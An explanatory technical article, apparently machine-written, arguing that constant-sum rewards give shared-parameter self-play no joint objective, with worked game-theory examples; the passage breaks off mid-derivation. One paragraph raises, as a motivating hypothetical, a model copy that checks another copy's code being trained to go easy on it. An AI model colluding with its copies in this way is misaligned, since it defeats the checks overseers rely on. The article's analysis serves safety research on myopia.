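# Why constant-sum rewards give shared-parameter self-play no joint objective

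## One network playing both sides of a game

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to receive more of it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play broadly, as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. The method is attractive because nobody has to supply examples of good play or find an opponent of the right strength, since the opponent improves as the program does.

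In shared-parameter self-play, one neural network plays both sides of a game with the same current parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, written together as θ), so any change to them changes both players at once. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go from the research company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play with only the rules, and it played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, took its training games from the best player so far, which a newer player replaced only after beating it by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this contest and always used the network's latest parameters to choose moves for both sides.

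Researchers now train language models the same way. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. One 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no problems like those in the benchmarks.

### Seats, trajectories and returns

Tic-tac-toe is a simple example of a game with two seats, which are the positions a player can take. Seat 1 plays crosses and moves first, and seat 2 plays noughts. One game, from the empty board to the end, is an episode. Its trajectory is the full record of what each seat saw and did, which consists of five to nine moves and the board before each one. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits this record into a separate trajectory for each seat. A seat's return is the total reward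 it receives over the episode. In tic-tac-toe, all the reward comes at the end, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A network that plays both seats usually needs a seat label, the part of its input that identifies which seat it is playing. Liu and colleagues put the label in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a language model's input. AlphaZero's input is a stack of board-sized grids, one of which encodes only the colour of the player to move. The label is redundant in tic-tac-toe, where an even number of marks on the board means that seat 1 is to move, but it may add information in poker. The label lets one set of parameters hold two strategies, such as an aggressive one for the first mover and a patient one for the second, so sharing parameters does not force the two players to behave alike.

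One seat can also have an advantage over the other. When both tic-tac-toe players choose their squares at random, the first wins about 58% of games, the second wins about 29%, and the rest are draws. The average return is then roughly +0.30 for seat 1 and −0.30 for seat 2. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) points out that many games keep such an imbalance even under optimal play. In tic-tac-toe the imbalance disappears, because two perfect players always draw.

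### How a return changes the network

For every position, the network puts out a probability for each move. This mapping from positions to probabilities is its policy. The simplest way to improve a policy is to play some games and then raise the log-probability of each move in proportion to the return that followed, so that moves before a win become likelier and moves before a loss become rarer. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives the formula behind this rule, the policy gradient. With m_k for the k-th move of the learning player and o_k for what that player saw before making it, the formula reads:

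∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_k ∇ log π_θ(m_k | o_k) ]

J(θ) is the learner's expected return, R(τ) is its return in the game with trajectory τ, π_θ is the policy, and E is the average over the games that the policy produces. ∇ is the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter, which points in the direction of steepest increase.

The logarithm appears because the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The probability of a whole game is a product of factors, one for each move and one for each chance event in the rules, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms that come from the rules do not depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero. A programmer can therefore estimate the gradient from finished games alone, without differentiating the rules of chess.

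Suppose an untrained tic-tac-toe network gives each of the nine opening squares a probability of 1/9, plays the centre, and wins. One step of size 0.1 on the nine scores that produce those probabilities raises the centre from 11.1% to about 12.1%. If it had lost, the centre would have dropped to about 10.2%, and a draw would have changed nothing. Every move the winner makes gets this credit, even a blunder, so it takes many games for good moves to become more likely than bad ones.

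To reduce that noise, most systems subtract a baseline from the return, a number that doesn't depend on the moves being scored. Li and colleagues note that this changes the variance of the update but not its average. Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average for each game and seat. With random players at tic-tac-toe, seat 1 tends to win, so a win would count as about 0.70 from seat 1 and about 1.30 from seat 2.

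The formula has one learner, but self-play has two players, each with its own return. Li and colleagues treat each player in turn as the learner, hold the other player's moves fixed as part of the environment, and add the two gradients. This procedure makes learning possible, as a later section explains. AlphaZero trains its network less directly, to predict the result of the game and to imitate the moves that a tree search prefers.

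### Two seats, two expected returns

Let V1(a,b) be the expected return of seat 1 when seat 1 plays with parameters a and seat 2 with parameters b, and let V2(a,b) be the expected return of seat 2 in the same games. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) writes the payoff similarly, as a function f(x,y) of both players' parameters, and mentions that one can set x = y by sharing them. In shared-parameter self-play a = b = θ, so the two expected returns become V1(θ,θ) and V2(θ,θ).

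Keeping the two slots of V1 separate shows why V1(θ,θ) can fall while the network becomes much stronger, since its opponent improves in the same way. In tic-tac-toe, V1 is about 0.30 when both players move at random. It rises well above that if a perfect player replaces only the one in seat 1, but falls to 0 if perfect players take both seats.

A game is constant-sum when the two seats' returns add up to the same number c however the game is played. Chess is constant-sum under both of its usual scorings. Tournament players count 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, so the two scores always add up to 1. Programmers tend to prefer +1, 0 and −1, which always add up to 0, and a game with c = 0 is called zero-sum. Doubling each score and subtracting one converts the first scoring to the second without changing what counts as good play.

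The phrase "in every possible game" is meant literally. *Stratagem* (2026), which also trains language models by self-play, states the zero-sum condition both for each trajectory, R1(τ) = −R0(τ), and for the rewards at each step. A game whose returns cancel only on average over some set of matches would not meet this condition.

AlphaZero's chess results give real values for the two quantities. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports White's share of the points when the trained program played itself in games from the end of training, in 10,000 games at one second a move, and in 1,000 games at one minute a move. Black's share is the remainder, and both shares can be converted to the other scoring by arithmetic.

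| AlphaZero against itself | White and Black, scored 1, ½, 0 | Sum | White and Black, scored +1, 0, −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.541 and 0.459 | 1 | +0.082 and −0.082 | 0 |
| One second a move | 0.518 and 0.482 | 1 | +0.036 and −0.036 | 0 |
| One minute a move | 0.508 and 0.492 | 1 | +0.016 and −0.016 | 0 |

White's advantage shrinks as the program gets more computing time, but changing the rules can enlarge it. In "Torpedo" chess, where pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, Tomašev and colleagues found that White took 57.0% of the points at the end of training. The split of points between White and Black therefore varies considerably, while the total stays the same.

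### The question and the claim

It is reasonable to suspect that training one network to play both sides might reward the copies for helping each other, because the same θ governs both players. A change to θ that makes each copy help the other slightly more affects both returns. If it raised their sum, an update that followed the sum would keep the change.

The prisoner's dilemma is not constant-sum, so the players' total reward can go up. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, two prisoners each decide whether to confess or to lie. If both confess, each serves 7 years, and if both lie, each serves 2. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other serves 8. The totals are 14, 4 and 9 years. If one network plays both prisoners and confesses with probability p, the expected total sentence is 4 + 10p years. Confessing saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, but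 the two copies together do best when p is 0 and neither confesses.

The joint return is the expected sum of all seats' returns, which for two seats is V1(θ,θ) + V2(θ,θ). The joint gradient is its derivative with respect to θ, counting θ's effect through every seat. The joint return counts as a joint objective only if it varies with θ, because training cannot raise a constant. The prisoner's dilemma has a joint objective. If each year in prison counts as −1, the joint return is −(4 + 10p), which a network can raise by lowering p.

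The answer matters to people who want to train a system that pursues only its own result in the current episode, a property AI safety researchers call myopia. Such a system is appealing partly because it would have no reason to give up anything now to benefit another copy of itself. Suppose a company has one copy of a model write code and a second copy check it. The check is much less useful if training has rewarded the two for going easy on each other. Self-play could plausibly teach that habit because the other player is always a copy, so anyone relying on self-play to produce a myopic system would want to know whether the training rewards it.

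If the two seats' returns add up to the same number however the game is played, then the joint return of shared-parameter self-play equals that number for every θ, so the joint gradient is zero and training has no joint objective. Li and colleagues define their training objective separately for each seat because, in the zero-sum case, the return averaged over both seats is "identically zero".

The claim rests on four assumptions:

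1. The sum of the returns is exactly constant.
2. The game has two seats, and the network fills both.
3. The reward function stays fixed throughout training.
4. Nothing besides the outcome of the game enters the training update.

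## The proof that the joint gradient is zero

Two short proofs support the claim. The first uses only expected returns. The second starts from the estimates a training program computes from finished games, so it also covers single games, where chance can produce an update even though the average update is zero.

### A constant has zero derivative

Let R1(τ) and R2(τ) be the two seats' returns in the game with trajectory τ. In a constant-sum game they add up to c for every τ, and the average of a number that is always c is c:

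V1(θ,θ) + V2(θ,θ) = E[R1(τ) + R2(τ)] = E[c] = c

Changing θ alters how often each game occurs, but every game contributes the same c to the joint return. The joint return is therefore the same for every θ, so its gradient is zero.

The joint return is the same for every θ, so no change to θ, however large, can raise it. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a network that always let the first mover win would have expected returns of +1 and −1, which add up to zero, as do the returns of two random or two perfect players. A zero gradient at a single θ would be weak evidence that there is no joint objective, because the gradient of a real objective is also zero at its maximum.

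The argument holds for any network design and for games with hidden cards or dice. It doesn't depend on shared parameters. Since V1(a,b) + V2(a,b) = c for any a and b, two separate networks playing a constant-sum game also have no joint objective.

### The same result from the policy gradient

Applied to the joint return, the policy gradient formula from the previous section multiplies the sum of the returns by the derivative of the log-probability of the whole game:

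∇[V1(θ,θ) + V2(θ,θ)] = E[ (R1(τ) + R2(τ)) · ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]

P_θ(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ when θ plays both seats. The derivative of its logarithm, which statisticians call the score, is the sum of ∇ log π_θ over the moves of both seats, because the rules of the game contribute nothing to it. In a constant-sum game the first factor is always c and comes out in front:

∇[V1(θ,θ) + V2(θ,θ)] = c · E[ ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]

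The expected score is zero for every policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the standard proof for a language model answering a prompt, and the same proof works for games. The score of a game τ is ∇P_θ(τ) divided by P_θ(τ). Averaging weights each score by P_θ(τ), which cancels the division and leaves the sum of ∇P_θ(τ) over all possible games. The probabilities of all games add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0.

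A policy with two actions makes this concrete. Suppose the network shows one side of a coin, heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3, and that θ is a single number, the log-odds of heads. The score is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when the network shows heads and −0.7 when it shows tails. The rarer action has the larger score, and the two balance exactly:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0.21 − 0.21 = 0

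In a longer game, the expected score is zero at every move, whatever came before it, so the expected score of the whole game is also zero.

Han and Hu also describe the policy gradient as a covariance, which measures how much the reward and the score rise and fall together. A joint return that never varies has zero covariance with any quantity, so the joint gradient is zero.

### Noise in single games

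The proof shows that the joint gradient is zero when averaged over all possible games. A program computes the gradient from only a sample of those games, and the result depends on c.

With c = 0, the two returns sum to zero in every game. The program therefore multiplies each score by zero, and its estimate of the joint gradient is exactly zero for any number of games.

With c = 1, as in chess scored 1, ½ and 0, the estimator multiplies each score by 1. Suppose the coin above is the only choice in the game. The estimate is then 0.3 after heads and −0.7 after tails. Its standard deviation is about 0.46 for a single game, 0.046 when the program averages 100 games, and 0.0046 when it averages 10,000. These updates would move the network's parameters without favouring any direction on average.

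A baseline can remove this sampling noise. If the program subtracts b from the joint return, Han and Hu's variance formula reduces to (c − b)² × 0.21 / n for the average of n games. When c = 1, a baseline of 0.9 cuts the variance to a hundredth, and a baseline of 1 cuts it to zero. In practice each seat has its own baseline, but only their sum affects this variance. Li and colleagues compute their baselines partly from the average return of the other games in the batch. If the two seats' averages come from the same games, they add up to c, because the two returns in each game add up to c.

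Han and Hu point out one case in which the effect of a constant reward no longer averages to zero. Many language-model systems generate text with slightly different probabilities from those of the network they are training, and correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the system that generated the games showed heads with probability 0.6, while the network in training has 0.7. The weights are 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, for heads and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for tails, which keep the expected score at zero. But programmers often limit the weights to keep rare samples from dominating. If they allow only weights between 0.8 and 1.2, the 0.75 becomes 0.8 and the expected score becomes −0.014. With c = 1 and no baseline, training would then push the network slightly towards tails. The push comes from the limit and not from a joint objective, since the joint return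 is 1 whichever side the network shows. It disappears when c is zero or when a baseline removes c.

When c = 0, a programmer who scores both players on the same text may not expect the gradient to cancel exactly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that it does for GRPO, a common training method that judges each output against the others in its group. In their setup, the model reads a table of payoffs and writes a single answer containing a strategy for each player. The program scores that answer twice, with reward r for one role and −r for the other, and puts all the rewards into one group.

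If two answers have r = 0.6 and r = −0.2, the group's four rewards are 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 and 0.2, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the first answer weights of about +1.34 and −1.34. Both weights multiply the gradient of the same text, so they cancel, as do the second answer's weights. The game's rewards therefore contribute nothing to the gradient in any batch. Rewards of r and 1 − r would also cancel, because the group mean would be ½ and GRPO would subtract it.

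Nie and colleagues limit their theorem to this arrangement. The theorem doesn't cover separate copies of the model or separate groups for the two roles, and it omits the penalty that many systems add to keep a model close to its starting point. They avoided the problem by rewarding each answer for how close its pair of strategies came to an equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Ordinary self-play avoids it by weighting each seat's moves by that seat's return alone.

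### One seat's return through both copies

A programmer could also differentiate seat 1's return alone through the moves of both copies. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) does this to encourage agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. It adds an update that raises V1(θ,θ) and counts θ's effect in both seats. An appendix proves in three steps what this update does in a symmetric game, where swapping the players swaps their returns and changes nothing else.

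By Lemma D.1, the two copies have equal expected returns, V1(θ,θ) = V2(θ,θ), if each starting position is as likely as its mirror image. The proof pairs each game with the one in which the players have swapped places. When the same policy plays both seats, the two games are equally likely. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock against paper is as likely as paper against rock. Swapping the players also swaps their returns, so both seats have the same average return over all games.

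If the two expected returns are equal, each is half of their sum, so the gradient of one seat's return through both copies is half the joint gradient. This proves Proposition D.2. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore describe their update as equivalent to self-play in which the players share their rewards.

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows the difference this makes. If one prisoner confesses with probability p and the other with probability q, the first one's expected sentence is 2 − p + 6q years. A confession by the other prisoner adds six years to the first one's sentence. When one network plays both, p equals q and the sentence is 2 + 5p. Differentiating the return −(2 + 5p) through both copies gives a gradient of −5, half that of the joint return −(4 + 10p). The update lowers p until neither copy confesses, even though each would serve less time by confessing.

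Corollary D.3 applies the proposition to zero-sum games. The joint gradient is zero, so half of it is also zero, and the update leaves the parameters unchanged. If the rewards sum to any other constant c, each copy's expected return stays at c/2, so the joint gradient is still zero.

The lemma requires both copies to respond identically to mirror-image positions. Aghajohari and colleagues meet this condition by showing each copy the game from its own point of view. Murphy describes the same method for symmetric zero-sum games, where a fixed function rearranges the input so that a single policy can play either side. A seat label can break the condition, because one network could then play rock in seat 1 and scissors in seat 2, which makes V1(θ,θ) equal to 1. The joint return would still be zero, but seat 1's return would no longer be constant.

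### Asymmetric games and random seats

In an asymmetric game the return of seat 1 can vary even without a seat label. Matching pennies is a small example. Each player shows heads or tails, seat 1 wins a point from seat 2 if the coins match, and seat 2 wins a point from seat 1 if they differ. If one network shows heads with probability x in both seats, the returns are

V1(θ,θ) = (2x − 1)² and V2(θ,θ) = −(2x − 1)²

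They add up to zero for every x, but V1(θ,θ) is 0 at x = 0.5, 0.16 at x = 0.7 and 1 at x = 1. A program that followed the gradient of V1(θ,θ) through both seats would push x from 0.7 towards 1, where both copies always show heads and seat 1 wins every game. Half of that gradient comes from seat 1 learning to match seat 2 and half from seat 2 learning to be easy to match, so the program would be training seat 2 to lose. In tic-tac-toe, the same update would reward the second player for leaving the first player's winning squares open.

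Such a program's objective isn't joint, because seat 2 loses whatever seat 1 gains. Following V2(θ,θ) instead would push x back to 0.5.

Assigning the seats at random with equal probability restores the result. Each copy then has an expected return of ½V1(θ,θ) + ½V2(θ,θ), which is c/2 for every θ. In matching pennies at x = 0.7, this is ½ × 0.16 − ½ × 0.16 = 0. If a copy instead got seat 1 in 60% of matching pennies games, its expected return would be 0.2 × V1(θ,θ), which would give it a small incentive to let seat 1 win.

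Game theorists have long used this construction. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call it the canonical way to make an asymmetric game symmetric. A strategy in the enlarged game is a plan for both roles. Let a_il be the payoff to seat 1 when seat 1 uses strategy i and seat 2 uses strategy l. Suppose the game is zero-sum, player A plans i for seat 1 and j for seat 2, and player B plans k for seat 1 and l for seat 2. If each player is equally likely to get either seat, A's expected payoff is ½(a_il − a_kj). Swapping the two players' plans reverses the sign of this payoff, so the enlarged game is both symmetric and zero-sum. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) uses a related construction, von Neumann's symmetrisation, which also makes an asymmetric zero-sum game symmetric.

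### The joint return of a matrix game

For a symmetric game in which each player makes one choice, let A be the payoff matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the payoff for playing i against j. A mixed strategy x is a column of probabilities, one for each choice. The expected payoff for playing x against y is xᵀAy, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. When one network plays x in both seats, the expected payoff in each seat is xᵀAx, so the joint return is 2xᵀAx.

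A symmetric game is zero-sum when Aᵀ = −A, which means that the payoff for i against j is minus the payoff for j against i. Mathematicians call such a matrix antisymmetric or skew-symmetric. Since xᵀAx is a single number, transposing it changes nothing:

xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

The joint return equals its own negative, so it is zero for every mixed strategy. If the payoffs add up to c instead, every entry of A + Aᵀ is c. The probabilities in x add up to 1, so the joint return xᵀ(A + Aᵀ)x is also c.

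Any payoff matrix A splits into a symmetric part S = (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part Ω = (A − Aᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part drops out of the joint return, which leaves 2xᵀSx. In the prisoner's dilemma, with confessing first and lying second, S has −7 and −2 on its diagonal and −4.5 elsewhere. If each player confesses with probability p, 2xᵀSx equals −(4 + 10p), the joint return found earlier.

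The quantity xᵀAx also appears in evolutionary game theory, which studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes as successful ones spread. There, x lists the share of the population using each strategy, and xᵀAx is the average payoff, or mean fitness, when individuals meet at random. Akin and Losert (1984) studied the zero-sum case in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*. *Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity* (2017) notes that the average fitness is zero when the payoff matrix is antisymmetric, and uses rock-paper-scissors as its basic example.

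Suppose half of a population plays rock, 30% plays paper and 20% plays scissors. Rock then earns −0.1 on average, paper earns 0.3 and scissors earns −0.2. Weighted by each strategy's share, these payoffs are −0.05, 0.09 and −0.04, which add up to zero. In the standard model, the replicator equation, each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. Paper therefore spreads while rock and scissors shrink, but the average stays at zero. Soon scissors does better than paper, and the population follows a closed loop, as Hofbauer and Sigmund's results on the game imply.

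The opposite case is a partnership game, in which A = Aᵀ and both players always receive the same payoff. In these games, the average payoff increases under the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the strict local maxima of the average payoff are exactly the evolutionarily stable strategies, those that a small group of newcomers can't displace.

The contrast weakens when payoffs can depend on the shares of the population using each strategy. *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2025) proves that an antisymmetric matrix whose entries vary with x can reproduce any replicator dynamics given by polynomials, including those of a partnership game. One of its examples has three strategies, and an individual earns 1 for meeting someone who uses a different strategy and 0 otherwise. If the shares start at 50%, 30% and 20%, they even out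 and the average payoff rises from 0.62 towards 0.67. In the zero-sum version, an individual earns the share of the population using the opponent's strategy minus the share using its own. The shares follow the same path, but the average payoff is always zero.

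## Why the network still learns

Self-play can turn a network that moves at random into a strong chess player, even though the joint gradient is zero throughout training. This is possible because self-play programs don't follow the joint gradient. Each of the two returns depends on both seats' moves, so a change to θ affects the joint return in four ways. The usual update counts only two of them, the effects of each seat's moves on its own return.

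### Own-seat updates and cross-seat terms

Write ∂a for the derivative when only seat 1's parameters change, and ∂b for the derivative when only seat 2's change. Both seats start from the same parameters, so every derivative here is at a = b = θ. The own-seat update is

g = ∂aV1 + ∂bV2

and the cross-seat terms are

h = ∂bV1 + ∂aV2

Following g makes each seat play better for itself, while following h would make each seat play better for its opponent. Their sum, g + h, is the joint gradient, because it counts θ's effect on both returns through both seats. In a constant-sum game, whatever a seat gains through its own moves, the other seat loses, so h = −g and the joint gradient is zero however large g is.

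In the prisoner's dilemma, g and h don't cancel. If prisoner 1 confesses with probability p and prisoner 2 with probability q, then V1 = −(2 − p + 6q) and V2 = −(2 − q + 6p). Each seat adds 1 to g and −6 to h, so g = 2 and h = −12. Their sum is −10, which is the slope of the joint return −(4 + 10p) when q = p. Because g is positive, a network that follows it learns to confess, even though this lowers the joint return. Aghajohari and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning agents typically learn to confess every time in the repeated game too.

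Half of the joint gradient is nevertheless always present in the own-seat update. Let S = V1 + V2 be the sum of the two expected returns and D = V1 − V2 their difference. Then V1 = ½(S + D) and V2 = ½(S − D). Substituting these into g gives

g = ½(∂aS + ∂bS) + ½(∂aD − ∂bD)

g = ½∇S(θ,θ) + ½(∂aD − ∂bD)

The term ½∇S(θ,θ) is half the joint gradient, and ½(∂aD − ∂bD) is the competitive part, which changes each seat's moves to shift the difference D in that seat's favour. In the prisoner's dilemma, D = 7p − 7q, so the competitive part is 7. Half the joint gradient is −5, and −5 + 7 gives the 2 found above. The network learns to confess because the competitive part outweighs the joint one.

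In a common-payoff game, both seats always receive the same return, so D is zero for any a and b. The competitive part disappears, and the own-seat update is half the joint gradient. For example, if two copies of the network each choose a meeting place and both score a point when they choose the same one, ordinary self-play trains them to coordinate.

Leaving out the cross-seat terms is therefore not enough to keep a joint objective out of training. Constant-sum rewards do keep it out, because S never changes and ½∇S(θ,θ) is zero. The competitive part is then the whole update. Since V2 = c − V1, it simplifies to

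g = ∂aV1 − ∂bV1

Training raises seat 1's return through seat 1's moves and lowers it through seat 2's moves.

### Why the new network beats the old one

Suppose a program takes a small step of size η along the own-seat update, from θ to θ′ = θ + ηg. It then lets a copy with the new parameters play a copy with the old ones, and assigns the seats at random. The new copy's expected return is ½V1(θ′,θ) + ½V2(θ,θ′). Two old copies would each have averaged c/2. The step changes V1(θ′,θ) by about η g·∂aV1 and V2(θ,θ′) by about η g·∂bV2, so the new copy's expected return rises by about

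½η g·(∂aV1 + ∂bV2) = ½η|g|²

where |g|² is the sum of the squares of g's components. This is positive unless g is zero, so the new network beats the old one. The two returns still add up to c, and the old copy loses what the new copy gains. Once the new parameters fill both seats, each copy gains from its own improvement and loses as much to its opponent's, and the average return is c/2 again.

For example, suppose one network plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both seats, the same mix as the population in the previous section. Networks usually store such probabilities as logits, one unrestricted number for each action. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that under the policy gradient, each logit changes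 in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its payoff and the average payoff, which is zero here.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected payoff | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Update from one seat | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Own-seat update g, both seats | −0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Cross-seat terms h | 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.08 |
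| Joint gradient g + h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability after a step of size 1 | 0.454 | 0.361 | 0.185 |

Paper becomes more likely because the network plays too much rock. The new network wins an average of 0.026 points a game from the old one, close to the 0.024 that the formula ½η|g|² predicts. The new network is also a little harder to exploit. An opponent who always played paper would win an average of 0.30 points a game against the old network and 0.27 against the new one. Each network averages exactly 0 against a copy of itself.

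### How programs hold the opponent fixed

A training program has to leave out the cross-seat terms deliberately. Liu and colleagues do this by weighting each seat's moves by that seat's return alone. In the notation of the policy gradient formula, their update is

g = E[ R1(τ) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(m_k | o_k) over seat 1's moves + R2(τ) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(m_k | o_k) over seat 2's moves ]

Each m_k is a complete response from the language model, including the reasoning it writes before its move, and o_k includes the seat label and the name of the game.

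Suppose seat 1 wins a game of tic-tac-toe on the seventh move, after four moves of its own and three by seat 2. The two returns could contribute four weights:

| | Weight on seat 1's four moves | Weight on seat 2's three moves |
|---|---|---|
| From seat 1's return | +1 (own-seat) | +1 (cross-seat) |
| From seat 2's return | −1 (cross-seat) | −1 (own-seat) |
| Sum of both | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues' update keeps only the own-seat entries, so the winner's four moves become more likely and the loser's three become less likely. A program that kept all four entries would learn nothing from the game.

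Li and colleagues treat each seat in turn as the learner and define its objective as its expected return against a copy of the current policy "through which no gradient is taken". The copy has the same parameter values as the learner, but the program treats them as constants when it differentiates. Murphy points out that this reduces self-play to a single-agent problem, so methods designed for one learner work without changes.

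The cooperative update of Aghajohari and colleagues restores cross-seat terms and corresponds to the top row of the table. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with it learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Agents trained without it defected in the first round and did not cooperate with copies of themselves.

Aghajohari and colleagues also describe LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent accounts for its opponent's learning. The agent estimates how the opponent's parameters will change in the next training step and differentiates its own return through that change. Unlike the own-seat update, LOLA's update therefore depends on how the agent's moves will alter the opponent's later play.

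### The footnote that predicts no learning

In *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) study games with infinitely many players, such as a market with a continuum of firms. They train one network that takes a description of a player as input and returns that player's strategy, so all players share its parameters. The usual method for several players differentiates each player's return with respect to that player's own parameters, but here no parameter belongs to one player alone. A footnote gives the example of a two-player zero-sum game, in which shared parameters "would not change at all" because the two players' updates would be equal and opposite.

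The footnote is correct if the program differentiates each return through both seats. In that case, seat 1 contributes ∂aV1 + ∂bV1, seat 2 contributes ∂aV2 + ∂bV2, and their sum is the joint gradient, which is zero.

The footnote's claim does not hold in general for own-seat updates. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both seats' updates move the parameters in the same direction, each adding 0.09 to the logit for paper. The updates also agree in direction in every symmetric zero-sum game when each copy observes the game from its own seat's point of view. Both seats then face the same problem, so ∂aV1 equals ∂bV2 and the two contributions add up instead of cancelling.

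Martin and Sandholm's solution is itself an own-seat update. In each training step, the program

1. makes a copy r of the current parameters s,
2. picks a player at random,
3. lets r choose that player's strategy and s choose everyone else's,
4. computes the chosen player's return and multiplies it by the size of the population, which is 2 in a two-player game,
5. differentiates the result with respect to r only.

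With two players, the program picks seat 1 half the time and gets 2∂aV1, and picks seat 2 the other half and gets 2∂bV2. The average is ∂aV1 + ∂bV2, which is g.

Although the copy r has the same values as s, the gradient depends on which of them the program differentiates. Martin and Sandholm explain this with the function f(x,y) = xy². At x = y = 1, the derivative is 1 with respect to x and 2 with respect to y. If a programmer used one variable for both, the function would become x³, with a derivative of 3. In shared-parameter self-play, the derivative with respect to x corresponds to the own-seat effect on a player's return, and the derivative with respect to y to the cross-seat effect. The networks learned with their method. In several games, including the market, the average amount a player could gain by changing only its own strategy fell towards zero during training.

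### When learning does stop

Own-seat updates can still cancel in some games. Under a constant sum, g = ∂aV1 − ∂bV1, so the updates cancel whenever a change to θ has the same effect on seat 1's return through either seat.

In matching pennies without seat labels, for example, one network shows heads with probability x in both seats, and seat 1 wins if the coins match. If seat 1 shows heads with probability a and seat 2 with probability b, seat 1's expected reward is V1(a,b) = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). At x = 0.7, seat 1's own-seat term is +0.8, because more heads from seat 1 would produce more matches. Seat 2's is −0.8, because fewer heads from seat 2 would produce more mismatches. Both terms apply to the same probability x, so they cancel and g is zero.

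The same cancellation happens at every x, so the average update leaves x unchanged even where both seats play badly. At x = 0.7, seat 1 earns 0.16 on average but could earn 0.4 by always showing heads. Seat 2 earns −0.16 on average but could earn 0.4 by always showing tails.

Single games still produce noisy updates. When the coins match, the two seats' contributions cancel. When they differ, the update moves the log-odds of heads one step, up if seat 2 showed heads and down if seat 1 did. These two cases are equally likely, so the log-odds wander without a preferred direction. A seat label solves this problem by letting the network use a different probability in each seat.

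Learning also stops in the arrangement that Nie and colleagues analyse, where the program uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and scores one text in both roles. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) traces GRPO to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. Its predecessor, PPO, gets a baseline from a critic, an additional network that predicts the reward. GRPO instead subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so four outputs with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four had earned 1, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) identifies this as a practical weakness, because learning stagnates when the outputs are too alike.

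In the theorem of Nie and colleagues, learning stops even though the outputs differ. Both of a text's scores multiply the log-probability of the whole text, so each return acts on both players' strategies. The program therefore includes both cross-seat and own-seat terms, which cancel each other, as Martin and Sandholm predict in their footnote. This cancellation is exact in every batch, whereas in matching pennies it holds only on average.

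The cancellation comes from scoring the same text twice. Using a separate group for each seat wouldn't prevent it if the program normalised both groups in the same way. In the previous section's example, two outputs earn 0.6 and −0.2 as seat 1. A seat 1 group would give them weights of +1 and −1, and a seat 2 group would give them −1 and +1, so each output's total would still be zero. The cancellation wouldn't happen if the model wrote a separate text for each seat, because each return would then affect only the text written for that seat.

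### Two meanings of "no objective"

In a constant-sum game, self-play has no joint objective because the joint return never changes. The own-seat update might still climb some other function of θ. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) notes that there is generally no reason to expect such a function when several players each follow the gradient of their own return.

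The Jacobian can help distinguish updates that are the gradient of some function from those that aren't. It is the matrix of derivatives that shows how each component of the update changes with each parameter. If the update is a gradient, its Jacobian contains the second derivatives of the underlying function. The order of differentiation doesn't affect a second derivative, so the matrix must be symmetric.

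Matching pennies with seat labels fails this test. Let the network show heads with probability x in seat 1 and y in seat 2, so that θ = (x, y) and V1(θ,θ) = (2x − 1)(2y − 1). The own-seat update is

g = ( 2(2y − 1), −2(2x − 1) )

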